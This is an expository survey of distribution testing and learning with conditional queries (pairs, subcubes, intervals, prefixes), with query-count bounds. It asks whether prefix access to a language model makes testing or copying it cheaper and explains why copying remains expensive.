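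For equivalence testing, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues designed a tester with one round of adaptivity and about log N queries. Its first batch of queries draws about 20/ε outcomes from P and samples from random sets of every density. The second batch compares each drawn outcome with each set and with individual members of the sets. In 2024 this was a large improvement on log^12 N, but Kamath's tester now matches that growth in N without adaptivity. The 2024 tester's query count also grows as 1/ε⁹, and with its published constants a single estimate takes more than 10^40 queries at ε = 0.1.

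Getting from log N to log log N requires a search for the right scale. Binary search over 41 candidate scales takes six steps, each depending on the one before. Testing six candidates at a time would take only two batches, but about twice as many tests. Kamath leaves open how many rounds an equivalence tester needs to reach log log N.

A non-adaptive tester fixes all its queries in advance, like someone examining a language model who writes every prompt before seeing any reply. An adaptive tester can read each reply before choosing the next query. In the worst case, the number of queries a non-adaptive tester needs to test uniformity or identity grows with the logarithm of the number of possible strings, which is proportional to their length. An adaptive tester can perform either test with a number of queries that doesn't depend on length. Both results assume that each query can select any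 set of strings. The non-adaptive testers use random sets scattered over the whole domain, which fixing a prefix cannot produce. These theorems therefore do not by themselves determine how many queries a copier limited to prefixes needs.

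## Pairs, intervals, subcubes and prefixes: how the allowed sets change the savings

Few real systems accept an arbitrary set as a query. Adar, Fischer and Levi (2024), in *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries*, argue that anyone who can restrict a distribution to any subset probably already has an explicit description of the distribution and has no need to sample. Researchers have therefore studied oracles that accept only certain kinds of set, and the savings over ordinary sampling depend heavily on which kind.

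### Restricted queries on three-bit strings

Three-bit strings give N = 8 outcomes, from 000 to 111. For each kind of query, the table shows one allowed set and the total number of allowed sets. The counts exclude single-string sets and include the set of all eight strings, which gives an ordinary sample.

| Query | Allowed sets | Example | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | any strings | {000, 011, 101, 110} | 247 |
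| Bounded size (here at most 3) | any few strings | {000, 011, 101} | 85 |
| Pair | any two strings | {001, 110} | 29 |
| Interval | consecutive strings in numerical order | {011, 100, 101} | 28 |
| Subcube | strings that agree on some chosen bits | {001, 011, 101, 111} (last bit 1) | 19 |
| Single-coordinate | strings that agree on all bits but one | {001, 101} | 13 |
| Prefix | strings that begin the same way | {100, 101, 110, 111} | 7 |

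A pair contains exactly two strings. Single-coordinate sets are the pairs that are also subcubes, and prefix sets are the intervals that are also subcubes. A subcube with a free bit before a fixed one skips some numbers, so it isn't an interval. Otherwise, intervals and subcubes have little in common. For example, {011, 100} is an interval, but its two strings differ in every bit. A set is both a prefix set and a single-coordinate set only when the last bit is its only free bit.

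Each restriction has a setting that motivates it. For pairs, Canonne and colleagues suggest a human expert who can judge which of two outcomes is likelier. Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty (2018) were the first to study subcubes in detail, in *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples*. Subcubes match the way people select database records by the values of some attributes, and prefixes match a database sorted by those attributes in a fixed order. For single-coordinate queries, *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the physical example of a system of particles that changes one particle at a time. An experimenter puts the system into a chosen state, runs it for one step, and repeats this until the step updates the particle of interest.

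When the alphabet has more than two symbols, some papers let a subcube query restrict each coordinate to any subset of the alphabet. Others allow only a weaker query, which can fix a coordinate to one symbol or leave it free.

### Pairs and small sets

Uniformity testing needs no more queries when only pairs are allowed, because the tester that makes about 1/ε² queries uses only pairs and ordinary samples. Identity testing does become harder, and Canonne and colleagues prove that with pairs it takes at least about √(log N/log log N) queries.

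The groups of outcomes from the lower bound for equivalence testing help explain this number. Suppose the known distribution D* divides its probability equally among r groups, each with many times more outcomes than the one before. In the unknown distribution, half of a group's probability may have moved to a neighbouring group. As before, pair queries reveal almost nothing about such a shift, so the tester can only count how many ordinary samples land in each group. That amounts to testing uniformity over r outcomes, which takes about √r samples. A domain of size N has room for about log N/log log N groups that differ enough in size to make pair queries useless.

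This bound is nearly tight. Gay and colleagues report that Narayanan later achieved about √n/ε² queries with pairs, where n is the length of the string. For strings of bits, n is log N, so N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1 give about 630 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Estimating support size, however, takes many more queries when the sets must be small. With arbitrary sets, an algorithm can do it with about log log N queries, but it uses enormous sets. Chakraborty, Kumar and Meel show that if each set may contain at most k outcomes, the number of queries rises to at least about N/k. Their hard case is distinguishing a support of two outcomes from a support of three. If the third outcome is too unlikely to appear in ordinary samples, the algorithm has to search the rest of the domain k outcomes at a time. For k = 1,000 and N = 2^40, that takes about a billion queries. The best known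 algorithm makes about (N log log N)/k queries, or 5.9 billion for the same values.

### Subcubes and independent bits

Even very large subcubes don't help when the bits are independent. Suppose each of n independent bits is 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε/√n or 1/2 − ε/√n, and the tester doesn't know which. Fixing some bits doesn't change the distribution of the others, so a subcube query gives no more information than an ordinary sample.

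The natural test estimates each bit's deviation from 1/2 and adds up the squares. The n true deviations contribute n·(ε²/n) = ε² to the sum. With m samples, random errors make the sum fluctuate by about √n/m, so the test can detect the deviations once m exceeds about √n/ε², and no method does better on this example.

A 2021 paper by Canonne, Chen and others proved that about √n/ε² subcube queries are also enough to test uniformity when the bits depend on each other in any way, so independent bits are about as hard as any other case. *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (Chakrabarty, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports this result, also proves that knowing the distribution is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never makes a string less likely, does not reduce the number of queries needed. In the paper's hard case, only about √n of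 the bits deviate, all towards 1 and each by ε/n^(1/4), so the squared deviations again add up to ε².

Much less is known for larger alphabets. According to Adar and colleagues, the best known uniformity tester whose queries can only fix coordinates or leave them free has an extra factor of |Σ|^21, while the known lower bound has only √|Σ|. If the alphabet is the 151,643 tokens of the Qwen models, these factors are about 10^109 and 390.

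### What single-coordinate queries can and cannot do

Chakrabarty and colleagues also give a tester for monotonicity itself that needs only single-coordinate queries. It draws a string, picks a random position, fixes all the other bits and checks whether 0 is more likely than 1 at that position. About n/ε² queries are enough, and no subcube tester can use far fewer. Ordinary sampling needs exponentially many samples in n.

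Lee, Qiao and colleagues (*Testing Unate Distributions*, 2026) extend this to unate distributions, in which each bit has its own preferred direction. Their tester makes about n^(3/2)/ε² single-coordinate queries. They prove that testers whose queries leave only a constant number of bits free need at least about n^(2/3) queries. Earlier lower bounds for subcubes used independent bits as the hard case, but that could not work here because independent bits are always unate.

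Identity testing with single-coordinate queries works only for some distributions. Suppose D* is uniform over the strings with an even number of 1s, and the unknown distribution makes a random half of these strings 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely. Any two of these strings differ in at least two bits, so every single-coordinate set contains exactly one string with an even number of 1s, and the query returns that string under both distributions. The tester can therefore learn only from ordinary samples, and it needs about √N of them.

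Gay and colleagues therefore assume that D* satisfies approximate tensorization of entropy. Roughly, this guarantees that any large difference from D* shows up when one coordinate varies at a time. They also handle mixtures of a few such distributions, using ordinary samples to check that each component has the right weight.

A prefix query solves the even-strings example easily. If it fixes all but the last two bits, exactly two even strings remain, and half the time one is 1.5 times as likely as the other.

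### Intervals, prefixes and the search for a position

The pair tester for uniformity does not work with prefix queries, because a prefix query can isolate two strings only if they differ only in the last bit. Two random strings differ in the first bit half the time, and then the only prefix set that contains both is the whole domain. At n = 40, a uniform draw from the whole domain returns one of two given strings about once in 550 billion queries.

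The number of prefix queries needed to test uniformity grows with n. Canonne and colleagues prove that uniformity testing takes at least about log N/log log N interval queries. The binary strings that share a prefix form an interval, so prefix queries cannot do better. Since log N = n, the lower bound for prefix queries is about n/log n.

To see where this comes from, suppose every bit is a fair coin toss except the one at a secret position i. A secret rule assigns 0 or 1 to each possible setting of the first i − 1 bits, and bit i takes the assigned value with probability 3/4. The distance from uniform is 1/4. A tester given i could fix the first i − 1 bits to any values, sample bit i a few dozen times, and detect the bias.

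The tester doesn't know i, so it has to search for it. If it fixes too few bits, the free bits before position i vary from answer to answer, and so does the value given by the rule. If it fixes too many, only fair bits remain. The answers look uniform in both cases, so the tester can't tell whether to try a longer or a shorter prefix, and it can't use binary search. Among q answers to the same query, two may agree by chance on the first 2·log₂ q free bits or so, which lets one prefix cover that many positions. Covering all n positions still takes at least about n/log n queries.

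Single-coordinate queries avoid this search because they can also fix the bits after position i. The tester draws a string, then fixes every bit except the first. Changing the first bit changes the prefix the rule uses, so half the time the rule gives the other value for bit i. When it does, one of the two strings is three times as likely as the other, wherever i is. A few such comparisons are enough for any n.

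### Testing equivalence with prefixes alone

Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty proved an inequality that makes prefixes useful for testing. The distance between two distributions over strings of length n is at most the sum, over all positions, of the average distance between their next-symbol distributions, where the average is over prefixes drawn from one of the two. If the distributions are ε-far, the next-symbol distances average at least ε/n per position. Bhattacharyya and Chakraborty's testers for uniformity and identity make about n³/ε³ subcube queries. Adar and colleagues note that when the symbols are bits, the same approach tests equivalence with about n²/ε² queries, the number needed to detect a difference of ε/n.

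They reduce this to about n/ε² with a tester that works as follows.

1. Draw a string from one distribution and pick a random position i.
2. Fix the first i − 1 bits of that string and sample the next bit repeatedly from both distributions.
3. Reject if the next bit's probability clearly differs between them.
4. Repeat, checking many positions roughly and a few precisely.

The saving comes from measuring each difference by the chi-squared distance and allocating the queries with Levin's work-investment strategy. Unless the next-bit probabilities are close to 0 or 1, a difference of ε/n at every position gives a total distance of only about ε/√n, because deviations at different positions partly cancel, just as the number of heads in n tosses strays from its average by about √n and not by n. Evenly spread differences must therefore be about ε/√n each to add up to ε, and detecting a difference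 of that size takes about n/ε² queries. If a single position accounts for the whole difference, the tester picks it once in n attempts and needs about 1/ε² queries to recognise it, which again gives n/ε².

The constants are large. Adar and colleagues prove that the sum of the chi-squared distances over positions is on average at least ε²/(24·log(2n/ε)). For n = 40 and ε = 0.1, this bound guarantees an average of only about one in a million per position.

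The tester needs only prefix queries, and from one of the distributions it needs only the next bit. It also covers uniformity and identity testing, because it can simulate the answers to queries on a known distribution. It can also test whether the bits are independent, again with about n/ε² prefix queries. If the bits are independent, bit i of an ordinary sample has the same distribution as the next bit after any prefix of length i − 1, so the tester can compare the two.

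For larger alphabets, Adar and colleagues test equivalence with about n·log|Σ|/ε² queries. One way to understand this formula is to write each symbol in binary, so that a prefix may end in the middle of a symbol, which restricts the next symbol to part of the alphabet. A language model that accepts only whole tokens does not support such queries. With whole tokens, comparing two unknown next-token distributions is an ordinary equivalence test over the alphabet, which takes about 2,800 samples per prefix for 151,643 tokens, ignoring constants and ε.

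Numbering the strings turns each prefix query into an interval query, so the tester also works on any ordered domain, using about log N/ε² interval queries. For N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, testing uniformity takes 4,000 queries by this bound, compared with 64 million by Canonne and colleagues' earlier bound of log³N/ε³ (base-2 logarithms, constants dropped).

*Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* gives testers that need even fewer interval queries when the distribution is smooth, meaning that no outcome is much more likely than the combined outcomes between it and a typical draw. In the worst case, the best earlier method for measuring the distance to a known distribution takes about log²N queries at fixed accuracy. If a sampler that should be uniform over N outcomes produces only a small set S of them, the new tester needs about log²|S| queries. It can also check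 a sampler for a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which has infinitely many outcomes, using about log²λ queries. In experiments, it ran up to 1,000 times faster than the earlier method.

The table lists the bounds for binary strings of length n, where N = 2^n. The last column gives the upper bound at n = 40 and ε = 0.1, with base-2 logarithms. All entries omit constants, and most omit logarithmic factors.

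| Allowed sets | Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound | At n = 40, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Uniformity | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Pairs | Identity | √(n/log n) | √n/ε² | 630 |
| At most k strings | Support size | N/k | N log n/k | 5.9 billion (k = 1,000) |
| Intervals | Uniformity, equivalence | n/log n | n/ε² | 4,000 |
| Subcubes | Uniformity | √n/ε² | √n/ε² | 630 |
| Subcubes | Equivalence | n^(3/4)/ε + √n/ε² | n/ε² | 4,000 |
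| Single coordinates | Monotonicity | n/ε² | n/ε² | 4,000 |
| Prefixes | Uniformity, equivalence | n/log n + √n/ε² | n/ε² | 4,000 |

The lower bounds for intervals and subcubes both apply to prefixes, because every prefix set is both an interval and a subcube. For these equality tests, fixing only the beginning of a string keeps most of the saving over ordinary sampling, which takes at least 100 million samples in the same example.

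### Estimating a string's probability one symbol at a time

An algorithm can also use prefix queries to estimate the probability of a given string. By the chain rule, this probability is the product of the probabilities of each bit given the bits before it. The algorithm can estimate each factor by querying the corresponding prefix and counting how often the string's next bit follows.

If the algorithm makes m queries per prefix and the factors are not too small, each estimate has a relative error of about 1/√m. These errors partly cancel, so the product of n factors has a relative error of about √(n/m). Reducing this to ε takes m = n/ε² queries per prefix, or n²/ε² in total. Ignoring constants, that is 4,000 queries per prefix and 160,000 in total for n = 40 and ε = 0.1.

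Very small factors take many more queries than larger ones to estimate to the same relative accuracy. Partly for this reason, an earlier method by Kumar, Meel and Pote takes about n³/ε² queries per string, or 6.4 million in the example. Adar reduces this to n²/ε² by tracking the error in Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of requiring every factor to be accurate. The divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal.

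For a single bit that is 1 with probability p, the divergence of the estimate p̂ from p is at most (p̂ − p)²/(p(1 − p)). With m samples, the expected value of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/m, so p(1 − p) cancels and the expected divergence is at most 1/m, however small p is. The bound relies on measuring the divergence of the estimate from the truth, because it stays finite even when a bit value never occurs in the samples and the estimate gives it probability zero.

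Divergence also adds up exactly along a string, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The expected divergence of the whole estimated distribution is therefore at most n/m, which is ε² when m = n/ε². Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, so the expected distance is at most about 0.07 for ε = 0.1. With the same 4,000 queries per prefix, adding up the errors of 40 next-bit probabilities would only guarantee a distance of at most about 0.32.

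There are 2^n − 1 next-bit probabilities, but Adar's algorithm estimates each one only when it is first needed, then stores the result and reuses it. Its answers are therefore consistent with a single distribution close to the original. A user can ask for the probability of any string under that distribution or draw a string from it, and each request takes at most about n²/ε² prefix queries. Adar calls this simulating the distribution. The method also works with intervals and subcubes, but not with pairs, because it has to split the domain repeatedly into smaller allowed sets, and the pair oracle allows only the whole domain and sets of two outcomes.

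### Why a single estimate takes n²/ε² prefix queries

Adar proves that estimating the probabilities of most strings with prefix queries takes at least order n²/ε² queries per string. In the hard case, a coin toss for each prefix decides which value of the next bit is slightly more likely. That value has probability (1 + δ)/2 and the other has probability (1 − δ)/2, where δ = √2·ε/√n. A string's probability then depends only on how many of its n bits take the more likely value.

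Changing this count by √n changes the string's probability by a factor of about 1 + 2.8ε, so the algorithm has to know the count to within about √n. The sampling error from a small sample of the positions would be too large, so the algorithm has to examine on the order of n positions. Each position takes about 1/δ² queries, which is of order n/ε².

Getting a whole continuation from a prefix query does not help much, because each further bit has roughly an even chance of differing from the given string, and everything after the first difference is irrelevant. On average, a query gives information about at most three positions. The proof applies only to strings of at least 4.5 × 10^16 bits, so it shows how the number of queries grows but gives no bound at n = 40.

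With arbitrary sets, estimating the probability of an outcome at fixed accuracy takes only about log log N queries, using a method Adar and colleagues found in 2025. They explain why a method that works down a tree of prefixes or intervals cannot match this. Such a method would also work with the weaker oracles that allow only those sets, and equivalence testing with those oracles takes a number of queries that grows as a power of log N.

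### A secret half-string

Restricting queries to prefixes can remove the saving for support size. Let n be even. In distribution A, the first n/2 bits are uniform and the rest are all zero. Distribution B is the same, except that after one secret setting of the first n/2 bits, the rest are also uniform. A can produce 2^(n/2) strings and B can produce 2·2^(n/2) − 1, almost twice as many.

To tell them apart with prefix queries, an algorithm has to find the secret half-string. A query that fixes at least the first n/2 bits checks only the half-string it contains. If a query fixes fewer, the oracle completes the half-string at random, so the answer still gives information about only one. Unsuccessful answers don't indicate which half-string to try next. At n = 40 there are about a million half-strings, and trying them one by one takes about half a million queries on average. At n = 80 it takes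 about half a trillion.

A subcube query can instead require bit n/2 + 1 to be 1 and leave all the others free. Under A, no string with positive probability satisfies this, so the oracle reports failure. Under B, it returns a string that begins with the secret half, so one query distinguishes A from B. If the oracle returns a uniformly random member of the set instead of reporting failure, two queries are enough, because the two answers begin with the same half under B and almost certainly with different halves under A.

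Pairs, single coordinates and intervals are of little more use than prefixes here, since each query can usefully check only one or two half-strings.

The distance between A and B is about 2^(−n/2), or one in a million at n = 40, because they differ only when the secret half-string appears. An equivalence tester with ε = 0.1 is therefore allowed to give either answer, and its low query count does not conflict with the exponential number of queries needed to tell the two supports apart.

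## Why a cheap test does not give a cheap copy

A tester needs only 21 pair queries to detect that a distribution is uniform on a secret half of the N outcomes rather than on all of them. A copier has to find out which half it is. When N = 2^40, that takes at least about 5 billion conditional queries, even if the copier may query any subset and base each query on all earlier answers. The copier needs more queries because there are a great many originals that are far apart from one another, and it must produce a different output for each, while the tester outputs only one bit.

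### Counting the possible originals

There are about 2^N ways to choose half of N outcomes. If each of two halves contains d outcomes that the other lacks, the uniform distributions on them are at distance 2d/N. Two random halves share about half their members, so their uniform distributions are usually at distance about 1/2.

We can build a list of halves that are all at least 1/4 apart by picking any half, crossing out every half closer to it than 1/4, picking another from those that remain, and continuing. Each pick crosses out at most about 2^(0.81N) halves, so for large N the list has at least 2^(0.18N) entries. If the original is on the list, a copy within distance 0.1 of it is closer to the original than to any other entry, so a successful copier can identify the original.

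A guesser with no access to the oracle can run the copier's algorithm and make up each reply by picking one of the N outcomes at random. All q made-up replies match the oracle's with probability 1/N^q, and when they do, the algorithm names the right entry with probability at least 2/3. The guesser therefore succeeds with probability at least 2/(3N^q). Without information, nobody can name a random entry from a list of M with probability above 1/M, so N^q must be at least 2M/3, and q must be at least about log M/log N.

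For the list of halves, this gives about 0.18N/log N queries. At N = 2^40, naming an entry takes about 200 billion bits and each reply supplies at most 40, so at least about 5 billion queries are needed. A tester only has to separate two cases, so the same argument with M = 2 shows only that it needs at least one query.

The argument favours the copier because it counts every bit of every reply as helping to identify the original. Fano's inequality counts only the information that the replies carry about the original (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019, *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*). If the replies carry I bits of this information in total, any attempt to identify the original among M equally likely possibilities fails with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M. Even for adaptive queries, I is at most the sum of what the individual replies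 carry.

### How little one reply can reveal

Kleinberg, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove a much stronger bound in *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers*, using Fano's inequality. Learning an arbitrary distribution takes at least about N/ε² conditional queries, even when the learner may query every subset. About N/ε² ordinary samples are also enough, so conditioning saves at most a constant factor.

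Their hard case resembles the uneven distribution from uniformity testing. The outcomes come in known pairs. In each pair, one outcome has probability (1 + a)/N and the other (1 − a)/N, but the copier isn't told which is which. With a = 0.2, a query on a pair returns the more probable outcome 60% of the time. That reply carries only 0.03 bits of information about the pair, compared with the 40 bits that the counting argument allows at N = 2^40. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the reply to any query, including one on a larger set, carries information at most proportional to a². The copier needs a number of bits proportional to N, and a is proportional to ε, so the number of queries must be at least proportional to N/ε².

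A tester can distinguish this distribution from uniform with 1,000 queries, because it needs to find only one uneven pair. The uniform distribution is already a copy within distance 0.1, so suppose a copier aims for 0.05. It reaches that distance if it gets a quarter of the pairs the wrong way round, since the distance is then a/4 = 0.05. Eleven queries per pair are enough to get just over three-quarters of the pairs right, but there are N/2 pairs, so this takes 6 trillion queries at N = 2^40.

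The matching upper bound comes from the simplest learner, which draws ordinary samples and outputs the observed frequencies. For any single event, the chance that its observed frequency is off by more than ε after m samples is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). There are 2^N events, so m has to be large enough to make this chance far smaller than 2^(−N). Slightly more than 0.35N/ε² samples are enough, which is about 38 trillion for N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1.

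Both bounds apply to prefix queries, because an empty prefix gives an ordinary sample and the strings that share a prefix form a subset of the domain. For strings of three tokens from the Qwen alphabet, N is 3.5 × 10^15, and N/ε² is 3.5 × 10^17 at ε = 0.1. That is too many queries to copy a language model by treating it as an arbitrary distribution, even over strings this short.

Restricting the queries can also make learning harder or impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a learner can succeed on every distribution only if each pair of outcomes appears together in some allowed set. A service that refused the empty prefix would fail this condition, because two strings with different first symbols would never be in the same set. The copier could then learn how strings continue after each first symbol, but not how often each first symbol occurs. Even when every pair appears together,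 learning can take about N²/ε² queries, for instance if every allowed set contains one outcome so likely that it accounts for most of the replies.

### Probabilities without their labels

An algorithm by Adar and colleagues seems to contradict these bounds. It uses about log N·log log N/ε⁷ conditional queries to learn a distribution's histogram, which is the list of probabilities without the outcomes they belong to. At N = 2^40 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 billion queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in 1/ε.

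The algorithm draws ordinary samples, estimates the probability of each outcome, and sorts the outcomes into buckets by probability. Each bucket covers a range of probabilities whose ends differ by a factor of 1 − ε. Outcomes less likely than ε/N have a total probability of at most ε, so the algorithm can ignore them. This leaves about 285 buckets in this example. The share of samples that fall into a bucket gives its total probability. Dividing this by the typical probability of its outcomes gives the number of outcomes in the bucket. An estimation error may move an outcome to a neighbouring bucket, but this has little effect on the result.

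The algorithm can use the buckets to write down a distribution that would be close to the original if someone relabelled the outcomes correctly, but it doesn't provide the labels. In the half-domain example, every possible original has the same histogram, with N/2 outcomes of probability 2/N. The algorithm can therefore give the same correct answer for all 2^(0.18N) entries on the list. Someone who assigned this histogram's probabilities to outcomes at random would typically get a distribution at distance 1/2 from the original.

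A histogram is enough to test any label-invariant property, meaning one that does not depend on what the outcomes are called, such as uniformity or having entropy above some threshold. The tester learns the histogram accurately and accepts if it belongs to a distribution within ε/2 of the property. It can use the same histogram to test every such property, with no further queries.

Chakraborty and colleagues had already given a universal tester of this kind in their original paper, using a number of queries polynomial in log N and 1/ε. It needs more queries than the later tester, but it conditions only on the intervals produced by repeatedly halving the domain. For binary strings in numerical order, those intervals are exactly the prefix sets. Someone limited to prefix queries can therefore also learn the list of probabilities with a number of queries polynomial in the length of the strings,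 but may still be unable to produce a copy.

### A test as expensive as a copy

When a property depends on the labels, even testing it can take as many queries as learning the distribution. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that testing some properties takes a number of conditional queries proportional to N.

Chakraborty and colleagues start from properties of bit strings. A tester for such a property looks up individual bits of the string, and earlier work had found properties that require looking up a constant fraction of the bits. Chakraborty and colleagues turn a string of N/2 bits into a distribution over N outcomes. They append the string's complement, which is the string with every bit flipped, and give outcome i the probability 3/(2N) if bit i of the combined string is 1 and 1/(2N) if it is 0. The complement ensures that there are equally many 1s and 0s, so the probabilities add up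 to 1. The result is again a distribution made of uneven pairs, now with a = 1/2.

Anyone who can look up bits of the string can answer a conditional query on a set S as follows.

1. Pick a member i of S at random and look up its bit.
2. If the bit is 1, return i.
3. If the bit is 0, return i with probability 1/3, and otherwise start again.

An outcome whose bit is 1 is then three times as likely to be drawn as one whose bit is 0, as it should be. This takes at most three look-ups on average, however large S is. A tester that used far fewer than N conditional queries would therefore give a tester for the string that used far fewer than N look-ups, which is impossible for the hard properties.

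For fixed ε, about N ordinary samples are enough to learn the whole distribution to within ε/2 and then check whether the result is close to the property, so conditional queries can improve on this only by a constant factor. Yet every distribution in this construction is at distance 1/4 from uniform, which a few dozen pair queries are enough to detect. Some properties, such as uniformity, can therefore be tested with few queries, but others cannot.

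### A simulator that still needs the original

Adar's simulator, built from prefix queries, comes closer to a copy because it assigns probabilities to particular strings. But it estimates only the next-bit probabilities needed to answer its users' requests.

After 1,000 requests about strings of 40 bits, it has stored at most 40,000 of these probabilities, out of about 1.1 trillion. If it lost access to the original at that point, it would have no basis for continuing a prefix with no stored probability. Adar designed it this way because storing something about every outcome would be impractical.

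The simulator is therefore not a copy in Liu and Moitra's sense. It is also an inefficient way to generate text, because drawing one string from it can take about n²/ε² prefix queries, while the original returns a whole string in response to one. Unlike a sampled reply from the original, though, the simulator also gives the string's probability.

### When the copier knows what kind of model it is

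In practice, a copier doesn't have to consider every possible distribution. The copier may know, for example, that the original is a network with a certain architecture or has some simpler mathematical structure. With such knowledge, the copier needs far fewer ordinary samples.

If the copier can write down a finite list of K candidates, choosing a good one is called hypothesis selection. The classical method, due to Yatracos in 1985, defines an event for each ordered pair of candidates: the set of outcomes to which the first gives a higher probability than the second. It then counts how often each event occurs in the samples and chooses the candidate whose probabilities best match these frequencies. There are fewer than K² such events, so about (log K)/ε² samples are enough to estimate all of them to within ε. This number does not grow with N, unlike the sample count of the observed-frequency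 learner, which had to estimate all 2^N events accurately.

The original need not be on the list. If the best candidate is at distance d from the original, the method returns a candidate within about 3d + ε of it. *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026) reduces this to 2d + ε, with the same number of samples up to a constant factor, by constructing a new distribution from the candidates instead of choosing one. No method whose sample count is independent of N can achieve a factor below 2.

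A simple argument from hypothesis selection and the counting bound limits how much conditional queries can help. Let P be the size of the largest set of models in the class such that any two are more than 2ε apart. Logarithms are base 2.

- A copy within ε of the original identifies which of the P members it is. A reply is a string of at most n symbols, so it carries at most n·log|Σ| bits. Copying therefore takes at least about log P/(n·log|Σ|) queries, whatever sets the copier may query.
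- Every model in the class is within 2ε of one of the P members, since otherwise it could have joined the collection. Hypothesis selection with these members as candidates takes about log P/ε² ordinary samples and returns a copy within 2 × 2ε + ε = 5ε.

Conditional queries can therefore reduce the count by a factor of at most about n·log|Σ|/ε², ignoring the difference between accuracy ε and accuracy 5ε. That difference is usually small for a class described by k numerical parameters, because log P grows roughly as k·log(1/ε), so a fivefold change in accuracy adds only about 2.3k bits. It can be large for other classes. For example, if all the members lie within 4ε of each other, any of them is a good enough copy at 5ε and the copier needs no samples, but reaching ε may still take many queries.

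Conditional queries reduce the number of samples needed to test uniformity by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the string, but the factor for copying can grow only in proportion to the length. With constants dropped and ε = 0.1, the factor for copying is at most about 4,000 for strings of 40 bits and 8,000 for 80 bits. The factor for testing is about √N, which is a million for 40 bits and a trillion for 80.

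For long texts, the bound allows very large savings. A reply of 1,000 Qwen tokens could carry 17,200 bits, so the largest possible saving at ε = 0.1 is a factor of 1.7 million. Reaching that limit would require every token to be completely unpredictable and also give the copier new information about which model produced it, which does not happen in real text.

The actual reduction in queries depends on the class of models. Suppose a model returns a string of 40 zeros with probability 0.96, and otherwise a 1 followed by 39 secret bits that never change. At ε = 0.01, a copier needs the secret bits, because two models with different secrets are at distance 0.04. With ordinary samples, the copier needs 25 draws on average to see them, whereas one query with the prefix 1 reveals them. Conditioning therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of 25, although the bound would allow a factor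 of 400,000. In the class of uneven pairs that Kleinberg and colleagues use, conditioning reduces the number by at most a constant factor.

### Independent symbols

When the symbols of a string are independent of each other, a subcube query is no more useful than an ordinary sample, for either a tester or a copier. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove this by showing how to answer any subcube query, and so any prefix query, with one ordinary sample. They overwrite the positions that the query fixes with the required values and leave the rest unchanged. Because the symbols are independent, the result has the same distribution as the oracle's reply. Each query uses a fresh sample, so the replies are also independent of each other, and the copier can still choose later queries adaptively.

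Such a distribution is nevertheless easy to copy, but only because we know that its symbols are independent. For bits, n numbers describe it completely, namely the probability that each bit is 1, whereas an arbitrary distribution over the same strings requires 2^n − 1. Rounding each of the n numbers to a multiple of ε/n changes the distribution by less than ε and leaves about (n/ε)^n candidates. For n = 40 and ε = 0.1, naming one candidate takes about 350 bits, so hypothesis selection needs about 35,000 ordinary samples, ignoring constants. The same kind of estimate gives about 10^14 samples for learning an arbitrary distribution over 40-bit strings.

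The argument does not extend to arbitrary sets. Suppose there are 40 independent bits, and either each is 1 with probability 0.516 or each is 1 with probability 0.484. A query on the set containing only the all-zeros and all-ones strings returns all ones about 93% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. The two strings differ in every position, so the small differences in each bit multiply. A subcube query cannot isolate these two strings, because any subcube containing both contains every other string.

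### Logits and computing time

The counting bound assumes that each reply is a sampled string. Some services give logit access instead, returning the full vector of next-symbol probabilities after a prefix. For the Qwen alphabet, this vector has 151,643 entries, which take up 2.4 million bits at 16 bits each. That is about 140,000 times as many bits as one sampled token, so the lower bound on the number of queries falls by the same factor. If the probabilities were exact, a single reply could in principle carry unlimited information, and the argument would give no bound.

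The bound also does not include computing time, and neither do the sample counts for hypothesis selection. Suppose the original is a network with a billion 16-bit weights, and the copier knows everything about its design except the values of the weights. There are at most 2^(16 billion) candidates, and about 1.6 trillion sampled strings are enough to choose a good one at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. But the known general methods have to examine the candidates individually. *Hypothesis Selection via Weighted Medians* (Zou, 2026) gives one of the fastest, which takes about K·log K/ε² steps for K candidates. With only 2^100 candidates, 10,000 samples would be enough at the same accuracy, but the method would take about 10^34 steps. A copier therefore needs a class whose structure makes it possible to construct a good candidate without searching through the list.

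## What prefix queries do give someone copying a structured model

For some classes of models, prefix queries let the copier avoid the slow search through candidates. Noisy parity is the standard example. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, point out that this saves computing time, whereas conditional samples in distribution testing reduce the number of observations.

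### Noisy parity from ordinary samples

A noisy parity model produces strings of n + 1 bits. The first n are fair coin tosses. The last is the parity of a secret subset of them (1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise), flipped with probability η. If n = 4 and the secret subset is the first and third positions, the bit after 1001 is 1 with probability 1 − η.

Two models with different subsets compute different parities for half of all prefixes, which puts them at distance 0.4 when η = 0.1. A copy within 0.1 of the original therefore determines the subset.

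With n = 100 and η = 0.1, the copier could collect 420 samples and count, for each of the 2^100 subsets, how often its parity matches the last bit. The right subset matches 90% of the time on average, and every other subset 50%. By Hoeffding's bound, a given wrong subset matches 80% or more of the samples with probability at most exp(−2 × 0.3² × 420). Summed over all 2^100 subsets, this is less than 0.2%, and the right subset is even less likely to fall below 80%. So 420 samples determine the secret, but checking every subset would take 40,000 years at 10^18 subsets per second.

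Without noise, no search would be needed, because each sample would be a linear equation in 100 unknown bits, and Gaussian elimination would solve 100 independent equations in about a million steps. But elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate, and a sum of ten noisy equations is wrong 45% of the time.

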